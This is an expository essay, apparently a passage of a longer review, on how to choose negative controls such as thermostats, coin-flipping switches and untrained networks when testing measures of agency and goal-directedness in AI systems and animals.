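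Rajcic and Søgaard looked for such traces in the weights and found none. In work reported in August 2025, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks that involved separating two clouds of points. They then trained linear and non-linear probes to identify each network's task from its raw weights. With enough networks for reliable statistics, the probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

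The experiment has no positive control, so it doesn't show that these probes could have found anything. If a network has ten hidden units, we can list them in 3,628,800 orders without changing what it computes, and each order gives the probe a different list of weights. We could check the probes by giving them each network's answers to a fixed set of points. If they could then identify the task, they had failed because they couldn't read it from raw weights, not because the networks were all alike. Separating two clouds of points is also a goal only in a weak sense, and other researchers might use these same networks as negative controls.

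### A language model agent in a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines tests of behaviour with probes of activations. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to move one square at a time towards a goal. It made an optimal move 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. In the most maze-like grids the figure was 66.6%. The paper doesn't report a random walker's score, but it would be roughly 25% to 50%, because usually one or two of the four moves are optimal.

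Rotating, reflecting or transposing the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to the agent's performance, but a useless key did. In grids with a key but no door to unlock, the agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent indifferent to the key should do so about half the time. The key is a negative control for the goal rather than for the agent, because an agent pursuing only the stated goal would ignore it.

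To see what the activations contained, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct the map. Each probe received the activations from the end of the prompt and a cell's coordinates, and predicted whether the cell held a wall, an open space, the agent or the goal. A probe with a hidden layer classified at best 75.7% of cells correctly, on 11-by-11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe.

That accuracy needs a comparison with a probe that is given only the coordinates. Walls surround each grid, so 40 of the 121 cells in an 11-by-11 grid are border walls. If the grid has no obstacles, a probe that labels every border cell a wall and every other cell open is right about 119 cells, or 98%, without using the activations. Such a probe would do worse in a maze and would never find the agent or the goal. The real probe found the goal's cell 83% to 99% of the time, although it often labelled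 neighbouring cells as the goal too. Its success at finding the goal is therefore better evidence than its overall accuracy. Training the real probe with each activation paired with another grid's map would show how much of its score comes from the coordinates.

Another probe predicted the agent's upcoming moves. After the model had reasoned, the probe was right about the next move 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. From activations before the reasoning, it was right about the next move 41.5% of the time and about the next five moves 7.3% of the time. Guessing five moves correctly has a probability of only 0.1%, but agents tend to walk in straight lines. Suppose each move repeats the previous one 60% of the time. A probe that predicted the first move with 41.5% accuracy and then simply repeated it would get all five right 0.415 × 0.6^4, or 5.4%, of the time. So most of the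 apparent five-step plan could be a one-step prediction plus a habit. (The paper doesn't include this calculation or the one for coordinates.)

The researchers checked whether the probe was solving the maze by itself. If it were, larger probes should have done consistently better, but a two-layer probe outperformed a four-layer one. They did not report results for an untrained copy of GPT-OSS-20B or for shuffled labels.

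They also tested whether the activations affected the agent's choices, by replacing them with activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 attempts, while replacing all layers at once always did. As a negative control, they made 144 replacements that should have left the best move unchanged, and the agent's move stayed the same every time. This makes it less likely that the moves changed only because the replacements disrupted the model. But the single-layer results mean that even if a probe can read the goal's location from a layer, the agent's choice may not depend on that layer.

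Random behaviour is also the baseline for Everitt and colleagues, who tested eight language models on tasks such as building the tallest possible tower from blocks of unknown height. They simulated a random builder that picks blocks without measuring them. Its performance defines zero on their scale, so it passes as a negative control by construction. All eight models were trained. Including an untrained one would probably have achieved little, because it would produce gibberish instead of valid moves, and the researchers excluded runs that a model failed to finish. An untrained language model is therefore more useful as a control for probes than for behavioural tests.

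A better control for behaviour is a three-line program that measures a block a hundred times. It would score as extremely persistent on one of Everitt and colleagues' secondary measures, which counts how many times a model measures a block before answering. More measurements are supposed to indicate more persistence. Everitt and colleagues warn that a language model can get stuck repeating the same output, and that this measure doesn't distinguish habit from deliberation.

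### Untrained policies in a simulated fly

Kutscher, Keller and colleagues did include untrained networks in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (October 2026). They trained policies to control a simulated fruit fly using 20 methods that reward exploration or influence over the surroundings, with no outside task. Every tenth of a second, the policy chose one of seven movements, such as walking forward or turning left. They then tested the policies on a virtual version of an experiment in which real flies walk on a ball in the dark. In real flies, activity in one brain region weakly predicts whether a turn will be left or right, 8 to 15 seconds before it happens.

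The table gives the accuracy of classifiers that predict a turn's direction from activity well before the turn or during it. Guessing would score 50%.

| Source of the activity | 8 to 15 seconds before | During the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Best trained policy | 82.1% | 98.5% |
| Real flies | 66.5% | 72.1% |
| Five untrained networks | 49.8% to 55.8% | 81.2% to 95.7% |

A turn already under way is easy to read from an untrained network, because the network's input includes the body's movements. Without untrained networks for comparison, an accuracy of 95% might have been mistaken for an effect of training. For future turns, only three of the 20 methods beat the best untrained network. Nine others couldn't be scored because their policies never turned or turned in only one direction. A policy trained to find the source of a smell would have shown how a network with an ordinary external goal scores,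 but it couldn't be scored for the same reason.

Kutscher and colleagues also tried to predict future turns from the raw body sensors. This gave 79.1% for the best policy, so the network's internal activity added only three percentage points. They trained each method once, so another training run might change the ranking.

The untrained networks' low scores for future turns are also less informative than they look, because the way the researchers initialised the networks nearly guarantees that this control will pass. They gave the output layer very small initial weights, so an untrained policy should choose among the seven movements almost evenly. A turn eight seconds away then depends on about 80 nearly random choices that the policy hasn't yet made, so no classifier could predict it well.

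A harder control would be aimless but consistent, like the lamp that flips a coin at midnight and then stays on or off all day. Suppose a policy flips a coin at the start of each 30-minute run and then makes 90% of its turns in the chosen direction. It plans nothing, but a classifier that recognised the bias from the body's movements would predict its turns with 90% accuracy. The best trained policy is partly similar because its training method, DIAYN, gives the network a randomly chosen "skill" and rewards it for behaving differently under different skills. Each test run used one skill throughout, and some skills favoured left turns while others favoured right. An untrained network with the same kind of skill input scored only 53.9%, so training made the behaviour depend on the skill. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that the activity reflects a persistent strategy more than moment-to-moment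 decisions.

The real flies have biases too. One turned left 140 times and right twice, while another turned left 27 times and right 543 times. Always guessing each fly's more common direction uses no brain activity, yet it gives an accuracy of 61.4% when left and right turns count equally, about five points below the flies' 66.5%. The 61.4% is calculated from the published counts and doesn't appear in the paper. If the recordings differ enough for a classifier to recognise individual flies, much of its apparent ability to predict turns could come from their biases. Shuffling the turn directions within each fly, and within each run of a simulated one, would show how much of the accuracy a persistent bias can't explain.

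## Is a thermostat really without agency?

Few people would say that a coin-flipping switch has a purpose, but researchers have disagreed since the 1940s about whether devices like thermostats do. The thermostat's high scores on the agent-or-device test and on MEG are false positives only if such devices have no purpose.

### Purpose as feedback

An early defence of such devices came from the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, wanted to give purpose a place in science without appealing to causes that lie in the future. They looked only at what goes into an object and what comes out, and classified behaviour by asking a series of questions:

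- Does the object supply the energy for what it does? If so, its behaviour is active. A thrown stone is passive.
- Can we interpret the active behaviour as directed at some final condition? If so, it is purposeful. Otherwise it is random.
- Does the remaining error correct the behaviour while it is going on? This is negative feedback. A snake's strike at a frog is probably too fast for it.
- Does the object predict? A cat runs towards the place where the mouse will be, while an amoeba merely follows whatever it is reacting to.

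"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses a target-seeking torpedo as its main example of a purposeful machine and doesn't mention thermostats. A thermostat seems to fit its description, since the gap between the room's temperature and the setting controls the boiler. But the paper classes behaviour as passive, and so not purposeful, if the object only controls energy that stays outside it, as a soaring bird does with moving air. A thermostat arguably does the same with the boiler's energy, so on a strict reading only the thermostat and boiler together are purposeful.

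Rosenblueth and colleagues reject the view that all machines are purposeful, and their counterexamples would make good negative controls. People design roulette wheels to have no purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it doesn't move towards any final condition. The clock is the harder control, because a measure based on regularity alone would score it as high as a thermostat.

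They concede that their definition of purposeful behaviour is "relatively vague". Behaviour counts as purposeful if somebody can interpret it as directed at a goal, and the tailored utility functions showed that this is always possible. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that their definition of behaviour is also very broad. It covers any change in an object's relation to its surroundings, so even a motionless boulder "behaves" when a river flows past it, although this behaviour would be classed as passive and therefore not purposeful.

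### The simplest intentional system

Dennett calls the thermostat "as degenerate a case of intentional system" as could hold anyone's attention for more than a moment. He would grant it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and fewer desires. But he thinks even this is too generous, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if we connected it to different equipment, so it can believe only that something is too high or too low.

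Dennett then imagines giving the device an eye that can recognise shivering people, and enough geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if told it is in Winnipeg in December. It also buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs that the same internal organisation could do, until the device's states could hardly be about anything except heat and this room. Dennett finds "no magic moment" at which the device begins to represent the world. The differences are of degree, but they are so large that understanding a thermostat tells us very little about a person.

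Dennett denies that a lectern has beliefs because attributing beliefs to it adds no predictive power. The same argument may rule out the thermostat. He describes the intentional reading of a thermostat as a handy crutch for people with little mechanical aptitude, and says that engineers can do without it.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett excludes the thermostat with a "unity condition", which he proposes in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993). Under this condition, we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One mechanical rule covers every case, so we don't need to suppose that it wants food. If another animal gets food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, the food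 may be all that the episodes have in common.

One rule also covers everything an ordinary thermostat does. Bennett agrees that the condition is a matter of degree, but adds that some things "fall right off the bottom end of the scale". He also says the difference between animals and artefacts is irrelevant. Dennett's improved thermostat might therefore pass, since buying fuel, checking weather stripping and switching on a boiler have little in common except that they keep the room warm. The thermostat that tests its heater every morning would probably still fail, because two short rules describe all its behaviour.

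### Theories that demand more than feedback

Some accounts of agency require deliberation. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) says that an agent must be able to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate alternative actions, and reliably choose the one with the highest expected utility. In the paper's example, a person is deciding whether to walk to campus. The chance of rain is 0.8, getting wet is worth −10 and exercise is worth +5, so walking has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. The person should take the bus if its expected utility is higher than −3.

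Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook classes the thermostat as a "simple reflex agent", which acts on its current input by fixed rules. Adlam and colleagues accept that other fields may need a concept this broad, but they are interested in the kind of agency people show when they deliberate. They argue that a table of ready-made responses could not replace a world model in a complex environment, because it would need an entry for every combination of weather, buses and goals. A thermostat's table has only two entries, so this argument gives no reason to think it contains a world model. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also requires a system to have a model of outcomes and to adapt its behaviour when that model changes, and an ordinary thermostat meets neither requirement.

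In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) ask instead where a system's standards come from. They note that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour, so stability alone is too permissive a test. A cell continually rebuilds the parts that keep it alive, and things go well or badly for it depending on whether it can keep doing so. A thermostat's standard comes from its user or designer. More complicated behaviour wouldn't change this, and the same objection seems to apply to a chess computer. Anyone who excludes the thermostat on these grounds may also have to stop using game-playing programs as positive controls.

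Babcock and McShea's *Agency as Internal Control* separates agency from goal-directedness. A goal-directed thing returns to its path after a disturbance and can find that path from different starting points, because a larger field guides it. Gravity guides a rock falling down a well, so the rock is minimally goal-directed, but its agency is negligible because it doesn't control any part of itself. A bacterium has some agency because it controls its flagellum. A dung beetle has more, because it contains many levels of larger structures directing smaller ones. Even a hurricane has a little, because its rotation directs the eye and the eye wall.

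On this theory, outside guidance reduces agency. A bacterium that tumbles aimlessly has more agency than one following a trail of food, even though the tumbling one will eventually starve. If an experimenter covers a dung beetle's eyes, it can no longer steer by polarised light from the sky and wanders aimlessly, but it gains agency. Babcock and McShea consider this a strength of the theory, because organisms do best when they give up some control to their surroundings.

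The theory seems to reverse the usual ranking of two controls: a working thermostat, and one whose sensor is wrapped in insulation so that electrical noise inside the device works the switch. Like the beetle with covered eyes, the insulated thermostat is no longer directed from outside, so it should have slightly more agency than the working one. By the standards of most agency measures, that ranking would be a mistake.

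### Four conditions and a choice of frame

Abel and colleagues use four conditions for agency, based largely on work by Barandiaran and colleagues in 2009. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame. They don't take a side on whether a thermostat has agency.

An agent needs individuality, meaning a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which could count as part of the person or part of the world. We could draw a learning algorithm's boundary around the random number generator and the whole neural network, or around only the network's last few layers. For a thermostat, we could include only the box on the wall, or also the heater or the room. The choice of boundary changed the thermostat's semantic information from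 0 bits to 1 bit.

An agent has to be the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its own wings, but the energy that topples a wall comes from the wrecking ball. We have to choose which causal variables to consider to decide such cases, as Kenton and colleagues found with the thermometer.

**Normativity.** An agent needs a goal. The broken thermostat could have the goal of setting the room to 20 °C, and a rock could have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Whether such goals count depends on the principle we use to exclude meaningless ones.

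**Adaptivity** requires an agent to change its outputs in response to its inputs. A thermostat meets this criterion whenever the room gets cold, if any change of output counts. It doesn't if the rule linking inputs to outputs has to change, because a thermostat's rule is fixed.

A thermostat can therefore be an agent in one frame and not in another. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work. Their conclusion covers "any measurement" of agency, but their supporting claims are narrower. For instance, they say that in *some* cases the choice of variables determines the source of action, and that *many* systems are adaptive in one frame and not in another.

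Some systems could still get the same verdict in every reasonable frame, and a heater stuck on is a good candidate. Nothing it senses affects its output, so it isn't adaptive, whichever changes in behaviour we count. Extending the boundary to include the householder who repairs it would change which system we are asking about. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, the choice of boundary may seem different in kind from the other choices, but they say their argument doesn't rest on it alone.

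An answer can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A seated passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and perhaps 100 km/h relative to the track, and both figures are facts. Similarly, whether the thermostat qualifies as an agent is a fact once somebody has specified the boundary, the variables, the permitted goals and the relevant changes. Abel and colleagues lack a way to choose between frames, though they suggest predictive or explanatory power as one possible principle.

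### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and deny that goal-directedness has an objective measure. One of their arguments is about how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese at all, or just to stop being hungry. We could learn more by swapping the cheese for another kind, but there would always be further goals to tell apart.

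A thermostat's supposed goal could be to keep the room at 20 °C or only to keep its sensor at 20 °C. If we hold a candle under the sensor, the heater switches off while the room gets cold, so the goal must concern the sensor. If the sensor is a metal strip that bends with heat, the heater would also respond if we bent the strip by hand, which suggests that the goal concerns the strip's shape rather than its temperature. Each experiment rules out a possible goal, so the choice isn't simply up to the observer. But each one also moves the supposed goal closer to a description of the device's own switching, and almost any deterministic device looks goal-directed when described that way.

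Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that many models assume a single agent in an otherwise passive environment. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. Two thermostats in one room would raise a similar problem. Rajcic and Søgaard warn against concluding that something is absent because a model can't measure it, and the same caution applies to low scores.

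They regard a score as "just another observation" about the relation between a system and a model, though it may still be a useful tool. Dennett starts from much the same view but reaches a different conclusion. He accepts that two interpretations of a person may work equally well, but says that whether they do is an objective fact. A relation can be objective. For example, whether a key opens a lock depends on both the key and the lock, but not on who is watching.

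Kagan and colleagues disagree and hold that agency depends on what happens inside a system. They argue that behaviour can mislead because agency is a capacity. The best poker player at the table may lose through bad luck, and a brain keeps its capacity for agency even when the body can't carry out its decisions. They also object that agency would not be objective if it depended on a frame. They dislike that consequence, but it doesn't show that the frame-dependent view is false.

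Some people with brain damage have blindsight and respond to things they can't consciously see. Kagan and colleagues also suggest that these responses may not be agentic, because the processing follows preset criteria and the patients report no sense of agency. The responses could therefore serve as a negative control, with the same person's ordinary actions as the positive control. But the evidence comes partly from what patients say they experience, and a thermostat can't give such a report.

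### Reading a machine as a believer

Two formal frameworks are meant to specify exactly when we may describe a system as acting on beliefs and goals. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look for beliefs in a machine's internal states. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent has to infer the state of the world from partial observations.

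The observer imagines such a world, gives it a reward function, and assigns to each internal state m of the machine a probability distribution over the hidden states of that world. This distribution, ψ(m), is what the machine supposedly believes. The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions:

- After each input, the machine's new internal state corresponds to the belief that Bayes' rule would produce from the old one.
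- The machine's output in each state is the best action given its belief. In symbols, ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)), where ω(m) is the output and π* is the optimal policy.

Biehl and Virgo propose using the term "agent" for the machine together with such a problem. Unlike Orseau and colleagues, they don't ask whether the interpretation predicts behaviour better than a physical description does. The imagined world doesn't have to resemble the real one, so an agent's beliefs can be consistent but completely wrong.

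In the worked example, the internal state is a single number between 0 and 1. The machine gives one output if the number is below 0.1188 and another if it isn't, a rule as simple as a thermostat's. The way the number changes justifies the talk of beliefs. From 0.5, one input moves it to 0.648 and the other to 0.12, which are exactly the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for one of the two hidden states.

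The following applications to simple devices are not in the paper. A thermostat qualifies if we take its internal state to be its last reading, interpret "cold" as certainty that the room is cold and "warm" as certainty that it is warm, and reward heating a cold room and leaving a warm one alone. A stone qualifies trivially because it has one internal state, one belief and one available action, which is therefore the best.

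A coin-flipping switch doesn't qualify if the coin is inside it. The same input can lead to "on" or "off", but Bayes' rule gives the same belief in both cases, so a single optimal policy would require the same output. If the definition accepted any action that tied for best, the switch would qualify under a reward of zero for everything. If the coin is outside, its result becomes an input, and we can interpret the switch as having the goal of matching the coin. The verdict on a random policy can therefore depend on where we draw the boundary, as Abel and colleagues would expect.

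*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) ignores internal states and considers only how a system responds to inputs. It pairs the system with an imagined world that sends it observations and also produces a success signal it can't see. The imagined world therefore represents what the system supposedly believes and wants. The system is optimal if no other policy has a higher probability of succeeding at least once in that world.

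The attributed beliefs change by Bayes' rule, with the unusual addition that the system always assumes it hasn't succeeded yet. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it has already succeeded and is in one place, and a 10% chance that it hasn't and is in another. It should act as if it were in the less likely place, because its actions can still make a difference only there.

Every system has at least one reading of this kind. For a coin-flipping switch, we can imagine a world where success is impossible, so no other behaviour would do better. For a jammed heater, we can imagine a world where switching off even once would make success impossible. McGregor and colleagues suspect that explanations like the heater's will rarely if ever be fruitful, but their framework doesn't yet provide a way to judge which readings are better, which is a serious gap if it is to be used as an agency measure. They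 take no position on whether a thermostat is a true agent, but argue that a theory should explain the sense in which it behaves like one either way.

They suspect that the answer may lie in limits on memory and other resources, but such limits can give even a random policy a purpose. They discuss the absent-minded driver, a problem about making decisions without memory. In a simplified version, a driver has to leave a motorway at its second exit, but the exits look alike and the driver can't remember passing the first. Always leaving and never leaving both fail. If the driver leaves with probability p at each exit, the chance of success is (1 − p) × p, which peaks at 25% when p is one half. The single best policy without memory is therefore to flip a fair coin at each exit.

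### Which controls are uncontested?

The table applies these positions to three controls. Several of the entries are inferences, because most of the works don't discuss all three.

| What the position requires | Thermostat | Coin-flipping switch | Stone at rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active behaviour that feedback steers to a goal | Yes, with its heater | No | No |
| Beliefs and desires that help prediction | Barely | No | No |
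| Beliefs and desires that unify varied behaviour | No | No | No |
| Comparing alternatives with a world model | No | No | No |
| Standards that come from the system itself | No | No | No |
| Control over its own parts | Slight | Slight | Negligible |
| Consistent beliefs and optimal outputs | Yes | Not with the coin inside | Yes, trivially |
| Optimal behaviour in some imagined world | Yes | Yes, trivially | Yes, trivially |

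The stone is the least contested negative control. It qualifies as an agent only under definitions that also admit trivial readings, so a measure that gives it a high score is almost certainly faulty. The coin-flipping switch is nearly as safe a control when the goal concerns temperature, because heating a room doesn't put it in the absent-minded driver's position. The main exception is the internal-control theory, under which the switch has only a little agency.

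People disagree about whether a thermostat has agency, even though they could agree on its circuit diagram and on every reading it will ever take. Calling it a negative control therefore assumes a theory of agency, for example that agency requires deliberation or standards of one's own. Those who accept such a theory would consider a high score an error, while the cyberneticists would consider it correct.

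### Can a small positive score be right?

If agency comes in degrees, a thermostat could have a little of it, and a measure that gave it a small positive score would be correct. Dennett's view suggests this. Bennett also accepts degrees but puts the thermostat at zero, so accepting degrees doesn't settle whether a thermostat has any agency. Ferreira gives the thermostat partial credit, counting its setting as a minimal mandate, an instruction about what to achieve, but classes it as a "delegated system" and not a "delegated agent". On this account, a thermostat can get a low score without being an agent.

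If a Bayesian test returns 0.05, the observer thinks there is a 5% chance that the thermostat is an agent, not that it has 5% of a person's agency. MEG's score also measures something other than degree of agency, namely evidence against random choice, and the thermostat's score on it isn't small.

Even if agency comes in degrees, a small score has to be compared with a baseline. A kitchen scale that shows 2 grams for a feather may be right, but not if it also shows 2 grams when empty. If a thermostat and a coin-flipping switch both score 0.02, the thermostat's score is no evidence that it has any agency.

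## How should controls be chosen, and what does a false positive show?

A thermostat's score means little until somebody compares it with the scores of other systems under the same conditions. A researcher who wants to check an agency measure could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a positive control, such as a trained policy that steers a delivery robot to room 12, and decide in advance what counts as a high score.
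2. Build negative controls with the same number of actions, length of run and recorded variables.
3. Strike out any control that the definition guarantees will score low.
4. Score about a thousand random policies to see how high chance alone can reach.
5. Score the controls, then shuffle their actions or reverse what those actions do, and score them again.
6. Work out which error rates the results still allow.
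7. If a control scores high, find the cause before changing the measure, and test the changed version on fresh controls.

### Matching controls to the positive case

Suppose the robot chooses among four moves at each of 200 steps. Its MEG score can then reach 200 × ln 4, or 277 nats, whereas a thermostat with 100 on-off readings can't exceed 69. If neither made a mistake, the thermostat would score only a quarter as high as the robot, and a careless researcher might report this as a pass. An error-free thermostat would also score 277 if it had 200 readings and four power settings, with only one setting right each time.

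The gridworld paths that Orseau and colleagues tested aren't matched in length. The circling path has 25 steps and the random walk has 100. In total, the evidence for "device" is about 8 times as strong for the circling path as for the random walk, but per step it is about 30 times as strong.

A control matches a system most closely when only one feature differs. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, simulated two versions of a system that moves left or right around a ring. In the first, the effect of a move depends on a phase that changes from step to step, so the order of the moves matters. The second has no such phase dependence but has the same noise, budgets and costs. Median empowerment is 1.05 bits in both versions with one move, but with two moves it is 1.66 bits in the first and 1.12 in the second. Since the one-move scores agree, the two-move gap almost certainly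 comes from the order of the moves.

A researcher could treat the delivery robot the same way, keeping the building and the wheels and replacing only whatever chooses the moves. The replacements could be coin flips, one repeated move, a wall-following table and an untrained copy of the network. Another good control is a recording of the robot's moves from a day when it was heading for a different room. The recording has the same mix of moves and long straight stretches, but it doesn't respond to anything.

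The low scores of the replacements are informative only if the original robot scores high. It also helps to score versions of the robot that make 10%, 20% or 50% of their moves at random. If the first few errors bring the score down to zero, a control's low score could reflect poor execution rather than a lack of agency.

### What each control can expose

| Control | Fault that a high score can expose | When the definition guarantees a low score |
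|---|---|---|
| Constant policy, such as a heater stuck on | The measure rewards predictability, or the permitted goals can copy the actions | The measure requires actions to vary |
| Uniform random policy | The measure rewards variety or influence, or fits goals to noise | The baseline is uniform guessing |
| Thermostat | The measure can't tell a fixed rule from the pursuit of a goal, or it picks up the builder's purpose | An agent's rule has to change |
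| Passive object, such as a bottle cap | The choice of outcome or baseline makes a mere effect look like an achievement | The object has no listed actions |
| Untrained network | The score comes from the input or the architecture and not from training | Untrained networks are the baseline |

A measure can pass one of these controls and fail another, so a researcher who runs only one may miss a false positive. *From Prediction to Self* (2026) measures "agency gain" in small neural systems as the gap between two predictions, only one of which uses the system's own action. A constant action scores zero because the other predictor absorbs it into its baseline. But the gap was positive in an early phase of the experiment, when random perturbations drove the system. The paper attributes that gap to mechanical compensation for known perturbations, with no causal dependence.

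### Why passing by construction is no evidence

Tsiokos includes a system with only one available action and reports that its empowerment is 0 bits for one, two and three steps. The result had to be 0 because a channel with a single input can't carry information. The run could have revealed a bug in the software, but it doesn't test whether empowerment is a good measure of agency. The same applies to the uniform random policy, for which MEG is guaranteed to be zero.

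In Tsiokos's other null case, an outside schedule sets the next state of the world, and the system's actions have no effect. If the modeller treats the schedule as part of the world, empowerment is 0 bits. If the modeller mistakes it for the system's action, empowerment is 1 bit. Tsiokos calls this the schedule trap. Someone would make the same mistake by recording the switching of a heater's timer as the heater's choice. A measurement can fail this control when a variable is mislabelled, so passing it is some evidence that the variables are labelled correctly.

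A measure can fail a control only if some possible record from that control would produce a high score, and a researcher can check this before running it. If a proof rules out a high score, the control shouldn't count towards the measure's specificity. For example, if a measure passes ten controls it could not have failed and fails the only one it could, its specificity is zero rather than 10/11.

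MEG's guarantee doesn't extend to a score estimated from a finite record of random behaviour, so estimating one is a real test.

### How high can chance score?

MacDermott and colleagues note that an average over recorded runs can replace the exact expectation in MEG, which they call an unbiased estimate. The average is unbiased for any one model of behaviour chosen in advance, but MEG uses whichever model fits best, and choosing it after seeing the data biases the estimate upward.

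Suppose a coin-flipping switch takes 100 readings in the two-state room and happens to leave the room comfortable 55 times. The best-fitting rationality parameter β then predicts success 55% of the time, and the score is

100 × [0.55 × ln(0.55/0.5) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.5)] ≈ 0.5 nats

although the coin wants nothing. With 60 comfortable readings, the score would be 2.0.

Half a nat is also the average gain in log-likelihood from fitting one parameter. In a long record, the log-likelihood near the true value is roughly an upside-down parabola, and moving from the true value to the peak gains half the square of a standard normal variable. That square averages 1, so fitting k parameters raises the log-likelihood by about k/2 nats on average. Choi, Spencer and Miller (2026) correct for this bias when they compare statistical models in *Robust model selection using likelihood as data*.

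The table applies the rule to uniform random behaviour. Its last column gives the score that such behaviour exceeds only 5% of the time. These figures, like those for rooms, coins and thermostats below, are not from the papers.

| Goal that the researcher fits | Free parameters | Average chance score (nats) | 5% threshold (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Comfortable", with only β fitted | 1 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
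| Any goal about the final temperature | 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| A separate utility for each square of a 4-by-10 grid | up to 39 | 19.5 | 27.3 |

The last row has 39 parameters rather than 40 because adding the same number to every utility changes nothing. A policy whose true score was 6 nats would average about 26 in such a search and would miss the threshold more than half the time. A flexible search can therefore miss a weak goal as well as produce a false positive.

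One remedy for overfitting is to fit the goal to one run and score it on another. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) derives that a fitted model with k parameters does about k/2 better than the true model on the data used for fitting, and about k/2 worse on average on new data. A random policy's average score on the second run is therefore about −k/2, and overfitting no longer inflates it.

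The k/2 rule depends on standard conditions that agency measures often break. For example, if β can't be negative, the best fit for about half of all coin-flip records is β = 0, and the average gain falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A neural network that represents the goal may have thousands of weights, many of them redundant, and the search may stop before it finds the best ones. It is safer to simulate the uniform random policy many times, for as many steps as the real run, and put every simulated run through the same search. The resulting null distribution shows what scores the measure returns when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that this needn't take much computation. Twenty simulated runs allow a p-value as low as 1/21, or 0.048, and 100 allow one as low as 0.0099.

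The phrase "random policies" can also mean fixed rules drawn at random, which give a different null distribution. In the two-state room, all four fixed rules get the top score for some goal about temperature, so the thermostat's score doesn't distinguish it from the others. A room with ten temperature levels has 1,024 fixed rules. If only one of "on" and "off" moves the room towards the setting at each level, only the thermostat's rule and its exact opposite get the top score for staying near the setting, which is one rule in 512. Comparing the thermostat with coin flips tests whether random actions could have produced its score, while comparing it with fixed rules tests whether most of them would have scored as high. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends that researchers report which null they used.

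Neither kind of random policy reveals a systematic error, such as a tendency to give high scores to anything with feedback. To find such errors, medical researchers run the same analysis on many negative controls. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* calls the resulting spread of errors an empirical null distribution, and *Objective study validity diagnostics* explains that researchers can use it both to judge a study and to adjust its results.

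For an agency measure, the equivalent would be a few dozen different devices, such as clocks, timers, speed governors and toilet float valves. If the delivery robot scored above every coin flip but near the middle of the devices' scores, its score would show only that it wasn't behaving randomly.

### Shuffling actions and reversing the heater

Shuffling keeps the number of times a system took each action but breaks the link between its actions and its observations. The table gives average scores over 100 readings for any goal about temperature. Half the readings are cold and half are warm, and the weather resets the room each time.

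| System | Original score (nats) | Score after shuffling (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Working thermostat | 69.3 | 0.5 |
| Heater stuck on | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| Coin that heats 90% of the time | 37.8 | 37.8 |
| Fair coin | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The thermostat and the stuck heater start with the same score, but only the thermostat's score depends on responding to the room. If shuffling the actions doesn't change a score, that score comes entirely from how often the system takes each action. When the room is never reset, later temperatures depend on earlier switching, so a shuffled record would describe an impossible sequence of events. In that case, the researcher should replay the shuffled actions in the room, or in a simulation of it, and record the new temperatures.

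Reversing the heater can expose a fixed rule that responds to its readings, which shuffling can't do. MEG didn't detect this change earlier because it refits β each time, and a negative β fits a device that always takes the wrong action. The researcher can instead fit the goal and β before the reversal and then keep both fixed. Suppose the fitted model gives the right action a probability of 0.99. Before the reversal, the thermostat scores ln(0.99/0.5), or 0.68 nats per reading. Afterwards it takes the wrong action every time and scores ln(0.01/0.5), or −3.9. The thermostat that tests its heater each morning would score 0.68 again the next day.

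The positive control has to go through the same reversal, because a robot with a frozen policy may fail as badly as the thermostat when somebody swaps the wires to its wheels.

### What a clean record says about the error rate

If a measure correctly gives low scores to 60 independent negative controls, the results rule out only false positive rates above about 5%, at 95% confidence. If the rate is r, the chance of no false positives in 60 tries is (1 − r)^60, which falls to 5% when r is about 4.9%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains a shortcut that drug safety researchers use, called the rule of 3. If none of n patients has a particular side effect, the upper limit on its risk is about 3/n. For 60 controls, this gives 3/60, or 5%.

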